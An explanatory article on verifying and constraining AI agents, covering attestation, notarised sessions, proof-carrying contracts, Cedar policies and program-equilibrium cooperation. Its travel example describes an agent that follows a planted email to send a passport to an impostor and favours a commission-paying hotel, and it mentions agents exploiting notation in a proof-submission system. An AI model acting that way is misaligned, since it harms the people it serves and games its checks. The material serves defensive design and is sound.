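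*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) suggests adding occasional zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen answers. If the agency forged attestations, it would eventually be asked for a proof it can't produce. In simulations, the combined system kept 99% of normal throughput.

Attestation can also help with secret models. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues run safety tests inside secure hardware so that users can later verify they are using the model that passed.

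### Notarised web sessions and VET

Many agents send requests to a model company's server instead of running a model themselves. They would need the company's cooperation to get a proof or attestation of the model itself, but they can get a notarised web session without it.

An ordinary recording of the session proves nothing to others. A secure web connection gives both ends the same secret keys, so the agency's agent could invent a reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would. In a notarised session, a third party, the notary, holds part of the agent's key material. Neither the agent nor the notary can complete the session alone, and the notary never sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The agent can then reveal the question and answer to the verifier while keeping its password for the service hidden.

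The session shows that the company's server returned these words in reply to a request for model M. It would look the same if the company had secretly run a smaller model.

Grigor and colleagues built a framework called VET around such evidence. Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model and tools and the kind of proof a verifier should accept for each. In their example, a trading agent's document gives the exact version of GPT-4o, the server's address, hashes of the programs that write the requests and read the replies, and the notary's public key. For the agent's price feed, it names a committee of seven computers that have to confirm the prices. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so an agent that switches to a cheaper model gets a new identity.

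VET also accepts other kinds of evidence, including zero-knowledge proofs and attestation. One option is an attested proxy, a program in secure hardware that passes messages to the server and signs what comes back. It is faster than a notary but sees the messages unencrypted. Here are the average times for a short request and reply, in seconds:

| Model | Direct | Attested proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
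|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |

Newer models have replaced these, but the extra time depends on the transcript's length, not the model's size. Later messages take longer because each request repeats the whole conversation. Summarising older messages would limit the growth.

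Grigor and colleagues also built a working trading agent, which gets public market data through an attested proxy and has its trading decisions notarised. Each decision took 5.8 seconds with this setup, and 4.2 seconds when both the market data and the decisions went through the proxy.

A dishonest notary could help the agency forge a transcript. To guard against this, the family's agent could run the notary itself, since anyone can host the software. VET also doesn't stop an agent from presenting an old session as new or hiding unfavorable answers. Including a random number from the family's agent in each request would prevent the reuse of old sessions, but the agency could still ask several times and keep only the best answer.

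### A suspected substitution

This is how the four kinds of evidence compare:

| Evidence | Whom one must trust | Cost | Privacy | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The designers of the proof system and checker | 70–95 times the work of answering (FlashProve) | Hides the weights from the verifier, but the provider sees the prompt | Whether secret weights belong to the advertised model |
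| Running the model again | Whoever runs it | One fast pass per checked answer | The checker needs the weights and the text | Answers that nobody checked, and very small changes |
| Attestation | The chip maker and anyone with access to the machine | Up to 1.3 times normal execution | Can hide the prompt from the machine's owner | Whether the attested software works correctly |
| Notarised session | The notary and the model company | 1.2–7.9 times the waiting time | The notary sees no text, and the agent can hide parts of it | Which model ran on the company's server |

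Suppose the agency advertises Llama 4 Maverick and runs it on its own servers. The family's agent chooses the seed for each request and keeps the itineraries. It can't run a model of this size at home, so it pays an independent company to check them with DiFR. A different, much smaller model should be easier to detect than a rounded copy of Maverick. Detecting the rounded models in the tests took only a few hundred tokens, or a few thousand on mixed hardware, so one long itinerary might be enough.

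If the agency substitutes the small model in only one request out of ten, a single check will probably miss it. A sample needs at least 29 randomly chosen requests to have a better than 95% chance of including a substitution, because 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047. A family wouldn't order that many itineraries, but a consumer organisation could collect them from many customers. The agency couldn't evade these checks by using Maverick only for the auditors, because the checks would cover answers it had already sent to ordinary customers.

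The agency might blame a bad result on its hardware or software, which is plausible for small deviations. In the DiFR tests, one honest implementation differed from the others about as much as a version with 8-bit rounding did. The two sides should therefore agree in advance which implementations and precisions count as Maverick.

The family's agent could also demand a zero-knowledge proof that Maverick wrote the disputed itinerary, exactly as the agency had sent it, with the seed the agency had received. For 1,000 tokens, FlashProve would need about nine seconds to produce the proof, and the family's agent would need about 17 seconds to check it. An honest agency could provide this proof only if it had used the same whole-number version of Maverick for its customers as for its proofs, so the contract should require this from the start.

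An attestation from the agency's own machines wouldn't prove which model produced the itinerary, because the agency could have extracted the signing key and forged it. An attestation from the machines of a large cloud company with no stake in the sale would be better evidence, and it would be cheap enough to include with every itinerary.

If the agency buys its answers from a model company, a notarised session would show whether the agency requested the large model, and would add about a second to the first message. To learn whether the company ran that model, the family would need a proof or attestation from the company.

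## Requiring a proof before each action

Even if the family knew which model the agency's agent runs on, it couldn't predict what the agent would do with the travel budget and a passport. The agent might make a mistake, follow instructions hidden in an email, or favour a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Proof-Carrying Contracts, a framework that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore requires a proof about each action rather than about the agent. The agent can request any action, but each request must include a proof that the action keeps to the agreed terms, and a program checks the proof before anything happens.

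### The Airlock and the contract

Ciliberto and colleagues call this program, together with the software around it, the Airlock. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, including tools for booking hotels and sending the passport. Before signing, both sides use hardware attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running. The Airlock then takes custody of the passport and holds the agency's payment of 300 euros in escrow.

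These are the main parts of a contract:

- The state is a record of everything that matters to the contract. Here it includes the money committed, the bookings, the hotel ratings, the recipients of the passport, the status of the visa and the time.
- The constraints define which states comply with the contract.
- The view is the part of the state that the agent can see. The agency's agent sees the task records and its messages, but not the contents of the passport.
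- Each tool has a routine, which does the work, and a transition model, which describes the states that might occur while the routine runs. These include intermediate states and changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as the arrival of new mail.

There is also a control tool, which only the Airlock can use. It starts the contract, keeps it compliant between the agent's actions, and ends it if necessary.

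The travel contract has three constraints:

- spent ≤ 2000
- recipients of the passport ⊆ {consulate}
- rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

Money counts as "spent" as soon as the agent commits it, and the amount includes the highest possible fees. The contract also has the goal of securing bookings for all three nights and a visa. The agency receives the 300 euros once its agent proves that the goal has been met. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

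### Building the obligation

The obligation is the exact statement that the agent must prove for a requested action. The Airlock writes the obligation because an agent that wrote its own could choose a statement that is easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited changes to notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs.

Write C(s) for "state *s* satisfies the constraints" and D(i, s, s′) for "if the tool starts in state *s* with input *i*, its model allows state *s′*". The first condition is that every outcome the model allows must comply:

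for all s′: D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)

Suppose the agent wants to book a room for 900 euros and has committed no money so far. In the model, the records can either stay as they are or gain a booking and 900 euros of spending. The agent has to show that both outcomes comply, even though it expects the second.

The second condition is that the model must allow at least one outcome:

there is an s′ such that D(i, s, s′)

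Without this condition, the agent could collect its payment early. The model of the payment tool allows outcomes only from states where the goal holds. If the visa is still pending, the model allows no outcome, so "every outcome complies" is true because there are no outcomes to check. The tool's routine could still run and pay the agency. The second condition prevents this by making the goal a requirement for using the tool.

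The agent may not know the exact state, so it must prove both conditions for every state it can't rule out. If *v* is the agent's view, the full obligation is

for all active states s: if View(s) = v and C(s), then both conditions hold at s

If the view showed only that the agent had committed between 800 and 1,200 euros, the agent couldn't prove that committing another 900 would comply, because the total might reach 2,100. This would be so even if the true figure were 800. The obligation does let the agent assume that the current state complies, because the Airlock starts the contract in a compliant state and each later step has to preserve compliance.

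### The travel contract in use

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that serves the agency's interests and also falls for a planted email. These are its main requests:

| Request | Outcomes the model allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros | No change, or a booking at Belvedere | Rejected, because Belvedere has no rating |
| Rate Belvedere | Rating pending, or recorded | Accepted; the rating is 5 |
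| Rate Hotel Aurora | Rating pending, or recorded | Accepted; the rating is 8 |
| Book Aurora for 900 euros | No change, or a booking at Aurora | Accepted, because 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 |
| Send the passport to x@visa.io | Not sent, or sent in part or in full | Rejected, because x@visa.io is not the consulate |
| Collect payment, visa pending | None | Rejected, because the goal doesn't hold |
| Collect payment, visa granted | Payment in progress, or complete | Accepted; the agency receives 300 euros |

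The agent tried Belvedere first because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The address x@visa.io came from an email whose sender posed as the visa office. The Airlock rejected both requests because their obligations were false, and a false statement has no valid proof. It did not detect the commission or the impersonation.

If the other two nights cost 500 euros each, the total comes to 1,900. The agent can spend the budget unevenly and doesn't have to prove anything about its overall plan. But if the last hotel asked for permission to charge up to 650 euros, the agent couldn't book it, since 1,400 + 650 = 2,050. The actual bill might be lower, but the proof has to cover the highest charge the booking allows.

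The final payment requires proof of completion, which protects the family from paying too early. It doesn't require the family's approval, so they can't refuse to pay the agency for finished work.

### If the world changes during the check

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change meanwhile. The Airlock keeps running the control tool and publishes a new numbered view after each run. Each request gives a number *n* and the view its proof is based on. The proof must show that the action is safe in every state that up to *n* runs of the control tool could lead to.

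If more than *n* runs have passed, the Airlock doesn't carry out the action. It also rejects a proof based on a view from before the agent's last action, and each accepted proof is valid for only one action.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that runs jobs on rented computers within a budget. Say the budget is 100 euros, the bill so far is 70, and the current jobs add up to 1 euro a minute. Stopping all jobs takes up to 5 minutes, so the contract requires a reserve:

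bill + 5 × rate ≤ 100

Each run of the control tool waits 10 minutes, or stops the jobs if waiting would use up the reserve. The agent now wants to start a job that costs another 2 euros a minute. After one run the bill could be 80 euros, and 80 + 5 × 3 = 95, so the agent can prove that starting the job is safe. After two runs the bill could be 90, and 90 + 5 × 3 = 105, so it can't. (This assumes that starting the job takes no time.) The Airlock never runs the control tool and one of the agent's tools at the same time, so it has to accept the proof before the second run begins.

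The travel budget is easier, because spending changes only when the agent makes a booking. Delay matters more for the final payment. If the goal requires the hotels to be holding the rooms when the agent pays, the proof has to rule out cancellations while the Airlock checks it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main results. The first, which they call commitment, is that the state satisfies the constraints at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. They argue by induction. The control tool starts the contract in a compliant state. If the state is compliant, an accepted proof shows that it stays compliant throughout the agent's next action. A separate proof, which the Airlock checks before the contract starts, shows the same for every run of the control tool.

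The second result, completion, is that the contract ends in at most one of three ways. Something it needs, such as the escrow, is missing, so it never starts; it pays the agency from a state in which the goal held; or the control tool terminates it for an agreed reason. If the contract has started and has a deadline, payment or termination must begin by then.

Neither result guarantees that the family gets its trip. If the agent never finds an acceptable proof, it books nothing, and the family gets its escrow back after 30 days.

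The guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the travel contract |
|---|---|
| Sound checker | The checker never accepts a proof of a false obligation |
| Complete tool models | A tool can't change the records in a way its model omits |
| Safe control tool | It starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant |
| Correct execution | The Airlock carries out exactly the action whose proof it checked |
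| Faithful records | The family's actual charges never exceed the recorded amount |
| Adequate terms | The constraints and goal, if true of the records, protect what the parties wanted to protect |
| Isolation | The agent can't pay, send messages or edit records except through the Airlock |

The first four assumptions are enough to show that the records comply. If the records are also faithful and the terms adequate, the same holds for the actual money and passport. Isolation means the other assumptions need checking only once, rather than for each new agent. Attestation supports several of them, provided the attested software is correct.

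Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, since the parties check the software rather than the host. But attestation can be attacked physically, so a host with no stake in the trip would be safer than the agency.

It is also hard to be sure that a contract's terms are adequate. The travel contract doesn't specify where the hotels must be, so the agency could collect its payment even if the three nights were in three different countries. The contract also lets the agent book hotels before the consulate has decided on the visa. If the consulate refuses, the family gets back the 300 euros but may still owe up to 2,000 for the hotels.

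### What a wrong tool model does

An error in a tool model can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose the agent has committed 1,400 euros and proves that another booking for 500 would bring the total to 1,900. The model assumes that each request makes at most one booking. But the hotel's server is slow to reply, so the routine retries under a new reference number and makes a second booking. The total is now 2,400 euros, although neither the agent nor the checker made a mistake. In the design that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, a repeated request keeps its original reference number, so the payment company treats it as the same payment.

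The records can also comply while the actual charges don't. If the payment company lets hotels exceed their limits by 10%, the hotels could charge 2,090 euros when the records show 1,900. To prevent this, the Airlock would have to add 10% to each limit it records. The bookings would then count as 990, 550 and 550 euros, and the agent would have no proof for the third.

The Airlock also has to record a payment before it sends the instruction, because the company may charge the account before its reply arrives. If the Airlock waited for receipts, the agent could make several large bookings while the records still showed no spending.

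A digital signature on a booking confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but not that the hotel will hold the room. If the contract is meant to secure rooms, somebody has to promise that the hotel will honour its confirmations.

Without isolation, the agent could make the models wrong, for example by deleting an entry from the records. A model could allow for such interference. But if the agent could break the constraints during any action, no action would have a valid proof, and the Airlock would have to refuse every action to keep the system safe.

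Building accurate models for every contract would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules. A payment module would include its routines, their models, and proofs that the records remain accurate under stated conditions. Contracts with different budgets could share this module. Combining modules requires a further check that each one allows for what the others do. For example, an earlier payment may go through while the agent is booking another hotel.

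Some conditions depend on outside companies, and no proof can make a payment company, for example, respect its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each of these conditions, what evidence supports it, and which risks they have accepted.

### Leaving judgements to an appointed model

The constraint on hotels needs a rating, but the parties can't write a formula for a good hotel, so they appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. In the travel contract, the expert is a particular language model with a particular prompt, both fixed at signing, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. Its ratings count as true under the contract. A human reviewer could also serve as the expert.

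The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence. Otherwise the agent could keep asking about Belvedere until the model happened to give it a 7. But reusing ratings also preserves chance errors. If the model gives a good hotel a 5, the agent can't book it unless the contract allows the model to rate it again.

The parties get a condition that a program can check, but they give up any guarantee that the hotel is good. The proof shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. If the agency chooses the photos, it could leave out the building site next door, or submit a slightly different set to get a new rating.

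Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples before signing. They also suggest that the contract specify which evidence the expert receives and when new evidence justifies another assessment. These measures should help, but how well they work has to be tested empirically and can't be derived from the theorems.

### What exists so far

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean and published them with an implementation. This makes mistakes in the mathematics unlikely, but it doesn't establish that a real payment company or hotel behaves as it does in the model.

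The paper reports no trials with real agents. The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are only sketches. According to the paper, an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find proofs in time, and whether the system completes useful work without using too many resources. The evaluation should report completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects everything would never break a contract.

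For contracts as simple as the travel example, getting the tool models and terms right will probably take much more work than finding proofs. The obligations involve a sum, a rating and a list of permitted recipients, and solvers already handle harder queries in under a second.

If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company sees everything the agent sends to the model. The Airlock can keep the passport's contents from the agent, but the family's messages and travel dates would still reach the company. The contract has to either permit this or require the model to run somewhere more private.

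The theory currently covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracting and agents that share resources to a second paper.

### Proving permission

The idea of requiring a proof with each request is much older. In *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), Appel and Felten applied it to access control, where the proof must show that the requester has permission. The approach later became known as proof-carrying authorization.

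In their example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob doesn't know Alice's key, but he trusts Charlie to certify keys. Bob gives Alice the three assumptions that he uses:

1. Charlie is trusted to say which key belongs to whom.
2. Kc is Charlie's key.
3. Alice controls "read foo", meaning that if Alice asks to read foo, Bob should allow it.

Alice sends two signed statements. One, signed with Kc, states that Ka is Alice's key. The other, signed with Ka, is the request "read foo". Her proof then has four steps:

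1. Kc signed the statement about Ka, and Kc is Charlie's key, so Charlie says that Ka is Alice's key.
2. Bob trusts Charlie about keys, so Ka is Alice's key.
3. Ka signed "read foo", so Alice says "read foo".
4. Alice controls "read foo", so Bob should allow it.

Bob's server checks the signatures and steps in Alice's proof, but doesn't have to find the proof itself. This lets Appel and Felten use a logic so expressive that no program can decide every statement in it. Organisations can use this logic to define their own concepts, such as roles or limited delegation, and prove the rules for using them. Alice can include these definitions and proofs with her request, so Bob's server can check the request even if the definitions are new to it.

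The logic's basic rules take up 46 lines, excluding arithmetic, and the proof-checking algorithm takes up 1,540. Alice's theorem and proof come to 207 machine words, by a deliberately high estimate. A permission can expire because a signed statement can include a condition such as "if Bob's clock shows a time before T". *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten, 2002) describes a system for websites built on the same idea.

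Such a proof establishes that someone with the authority to permit the action has permitted it, but does not establish what the action's effects will be. The agency's agent could prove that the family authorised it to make bookings and then spend 5,000 euros, unless the permission included a spending limit and somebody kept track of the total.

### Letting a policy engine decide

A policy engine checks each request against rules written in advance and doesn't need a proof from the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, one of the best-known languages for such rules. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

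In Cedar, a rule for the family's hotel bookings could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"book", resource)
when { context.spent + context.amount <= 2000
       && 7 <= context.rating };
```

The application has to supply the total spent so far, the maximum charge and the rating. With accurate figures, this rule enforces the budget and the rating requirement as well as a proof would. Ciliberto and colleagues compare their system with a cruder rule that caps each night at 600 euros. That rule also keeps the total below 2,000, but it would reject the 900-euro night at Aurora. They acknowledge that an engine can enforce the exact condition if somebody has worked out what that condition is and a program can decide it. All three constraints in the travel contract are of this kind, so the example doesn't show that agents need proofs.

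*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes other advantages of the language's simplicity. Cedar has no general loops, so every decision finishes, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. In the paper's tests, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, two other languages for access rules. An SMT solver can also compare two sets of Cedar rules and find a request that one allows and the other rejects. Turning such questions into formulas and solving them took 75 milliseconds on average.

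*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. Cedar may therefore allow a request that a faulty "forbid" rule was meant to stop. Cedar has a tool that catches most such errors in advance, including references to information that may be missing.

Companies can already use Cedar to control AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar rules. Customers can write the rules in ordinary language, and the service translates them into Cedar. Like the Airlock, the service runs outside the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as untrusted because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance.

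AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets a user called John issue refunds of less than 500 dollars. By itself, this rule would also let John's agent issue a hundred refunds of 499 dollars. Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate such sequences. Under a proof-carrying contract, the parties can instead limit the total, and the Airlock determines what must be proved for each request. This approach still requires an accurate model of what a refund does.

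Proofs become necessary when no program can decide the condition. Suppose the family's contract lets an agent install software only if it never writes outside its own memory. By the argument behind Rice's theorem, any engine that always gives an answer and never admits an unsafe program must also reject some safe ones. The Airlock can accept any program that comes with a proof that it meets this condition. It will also reject safe programs that nobody has proved safe, but it can accept more programs under the same rules as AI systems get better at finding proofs.

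### Choosing between the three

A policy engine is the better choice for a company that controls its own agents and wants to enforce limits a program can check. It is fast, the agent needs no prover, and staff can read the rules. It can also work between strangers if both sides accept the rules and can verify which engine is running.

Proof-carrying authorization is more useful when permission passes through several organisations. For example, the family might authorise the agency to apply for a visa, and the agency might pass the job to a specialist firm. The firm's agent could send the consulate the two signed authorisations, along with a proof that together they cover the application. The consulate wouldn't have to know how either company assigns roles to its staff.

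Proof-carrying contracts make the most sense when mistakes could do serious damage, the two sides have different interests, and the terms concern the combined effects of many actions or can't be reduced to simple rules. They also suit deals in which payment depends on completion. For a small purchase, building and checking the tool models would probably cost more than the protection is worth, unless suitable modules already exist.

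The approaches can also be combined. If somebody proves once that a policy rule preserves the contract's constraints, that proof applies to every request the rule allows. The agency's agent could use the Cedar rule above for ordinary bookings and search for a new proof only for actions the rule doesn't cover.

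## Proving how an agent will behave

An Airlock checks an agent's actions one at a time, on a machine that both sides accept. Without such a machine, an agent would have to prove in advance how it will behave. The hardest promise to prove is a conditional one, "I will cooperate if you do", because each side's behavior depends on the other's.

Suppose the agency's agent can quote its lowest price or a padded one. The family's agent can say what the family really wants, or play down its interest to get a discount. They deal only once, and each chooses before seeing the other's choice. The table shows what each outcome is worth, first to the family and then to the agency:

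| | Agency quotes its lowest price | Agency pads the price |
|---|---|---|
| Family is frank | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Family plays down its interest | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here the honest option is to "cooperate" and the other is to "defect". The family and the agency each gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

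### Copies that recognise each other

The outcome can change if each principal sends a program to make the choice, and each program can first read the other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that it means neither principal could do better by sending a different program while the other's stays the same.

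One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals send this program, each gets 2. If one principal sends a different program, the other's program defects and the principal who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This arrangement breaks easily. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program can break it, as can rewording the rule to the equivalent "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two companies that write their agents separately would hardly ever produce identical text. Each could keep a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that people would then have to work out beforehand whom to cooperate with.

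Looser comparisons of program text are easy to cheat. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, decides based on what the other program will do instead of how it is written. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If a proof exists, FairBot cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

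When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, and around 95% guessed that both programs defect.

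Write □P for "P has a proof". (In temporal logic, the same symbol means "always".) Löb's theorem states:

if the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P

The condition □P → P means that if P has a proof, P is true. If P is "0 = 1", the condition means that 0 = 1 has no proof, which is to say that the axioms are consistent. By Löb's theorem, axioms that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. Consistent axioms of this kind therefore can't prove their own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

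To prove Löb's theorem, logicians construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then "if S has a proof, then P" has one too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. A checker can confirm the proof of S, and a written record of that check proves the statement "S has a proof".
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of P.
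4. The axioms prove □P → P, so P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if S has a proof, then P. But that is what S says, so they amount to a proof of S.
6. Since S has a proof, P follows.

Now take two FairBots, which may be written differently. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues reason like this:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
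2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of P. So the axioms prove "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Neither has to go first, because the proof follows from their rules and doesn't require running either program.

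It matters that FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that looks for a proof of defection and cooperates if it finds none. The same argument shows that two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule seems more generous. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt something like FairBot's rule before revealing their inner workings.

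### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. In the travel example, it then gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return. A cold virus, for example, could have made its host much sicker, but nobody feels obliged to help it spread in return.

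Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

The requirement about DefectBot excludes CooperateBot, but proving that FairBot meets it takes an extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, because inconsistent axioms prove everything. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an assumption when it searches for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

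The table shows how each program on the left acts towards the programs along the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Exact-copy program | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
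| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Agents with limited time to search

FairBot as described would have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the search to proofs of at most *k* symbols and proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This theorem implies that two FairBots with the same limit cooperate whenever *k* is large enough.

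The argument for cooperation is the same for every *k*, so the proof for a particular limit *k* consists of a fixed text and some copies of *k*. Its length therefore grows with the number of digits in *k*, which is only seven for a limit of a million. The proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough, but the theorem doesn't give a value for that threshold.

Critch shows that two programs, even if they differ, will cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if their proof-search limits are large enough. Each program's limit must also allow for the length of the other's code.

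Finding the proof could take far too long, because the time to try every possible text grows exponentially with the proof's length. But Critch and colleagues point out that if each program happens to try the right proof first, the search takes a fraction of a second. An agent could therefore send the proof along with its code, as in proof-carrying code, and the other agent would only need to check it.

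Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked much of this theory in Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The work took about two months, and Claude models wrote most of its 159,000 lines. It confirms that FairBots with a large enough limit cooperate, and it establishes what happens when FairBot plays against the program that searches for a proof of defection.

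That question had been open since 2022, but the argument that settles it is short. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each of the two programs into the other, and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

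Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects would make the "if" part false and the whole statement true, which would make the program defect. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Since experts misjudged a program of a few lines, principals should have such programs formally analysed before relying on them.

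PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. To cooperate with FairBot, it has to prove in at most *k* symbols that FairBot's own search for proofs of up to *k* symbols finds nothing when FairBot faces DefectBot. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist. If they don't, the limited version of PrudentBot defects against FairBot and even against copies of itself.

### Running the other program

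An agent can also learn what a program will do by running it. But if two programs always run each other, they never finish, because each run starts another. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs run each other, the chain of runs ends once one run cooperates immediately, which takes 20 runs on average. The earlier runs all copy that choice, so both programs cooperate.

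If the agency sends DefectBot instead, it gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, which averages 1.1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. But the family gets nothing in those 5% of cases, whereas FairBot would have protected it completely.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a short argument that programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Let A be "the simulator cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with the simulator". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the simulator cooperates, so □A → B. The simulator either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so B → A. Together, these imply □A → A, so A is provable by Löb's theorem. FairBot can find this proof, so it cooperates too.

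The simulator cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so no proof can show that it always defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore needs a small change so that it accepts a proof that the simulator defects with a probability of, say, at least 90%.

Simulation is more complicated with three parties, such as a family, a hotel and an airline. If each program runs the other two, and each of those runs two more, the number of runs almost doubles at every level and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program read the number of rounds to simulate from a list of random numbers. When it runs the others, it removes numbers from the start of the list, so they simulate fewer rounds. A program with no rounds left acts without running anything. A program can use the resulting history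 of simulated rounds to tell, for example, who defected first.

Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs finish with probability 1. Their average running time can still be infinite because they repeat the same simulations, but storing each result makes it finite.

If all the programs share one public list of random numbers, they can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, provided only that each player gets more than the others could hold it to by working together against it. Without a shared list, some cooperative outcomes are impossible. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. Each can also run off with more than a fair share, or pay for a lawyer to enforce a fair split. A pirate who defects with probability 3/4 averages more than 10.6 pieces, however the other two respond. The other two see defections in their simulations, but each simulation uses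 different random numbers from the pirate's actual decision, so they often punish a pirate who is cooperating or trust one who is defecting.

Simulation works even if nobody can prove anything about the other program. With language models, however, a single decision at the 5% setting would take 20 runs of large models. The agency would also have to hand over its model or let the family use it on secure hardware. The family could then test the model with invented customers until it found the lowest price the model would accept.

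### What the theory takes for granted

The theory assumes that the code an agent shows is the code that makes its decisions. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code notably artificial. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can show which program ran, but neither stops an agency's staff from cancelling a booking by telephone after its program has cooperated.

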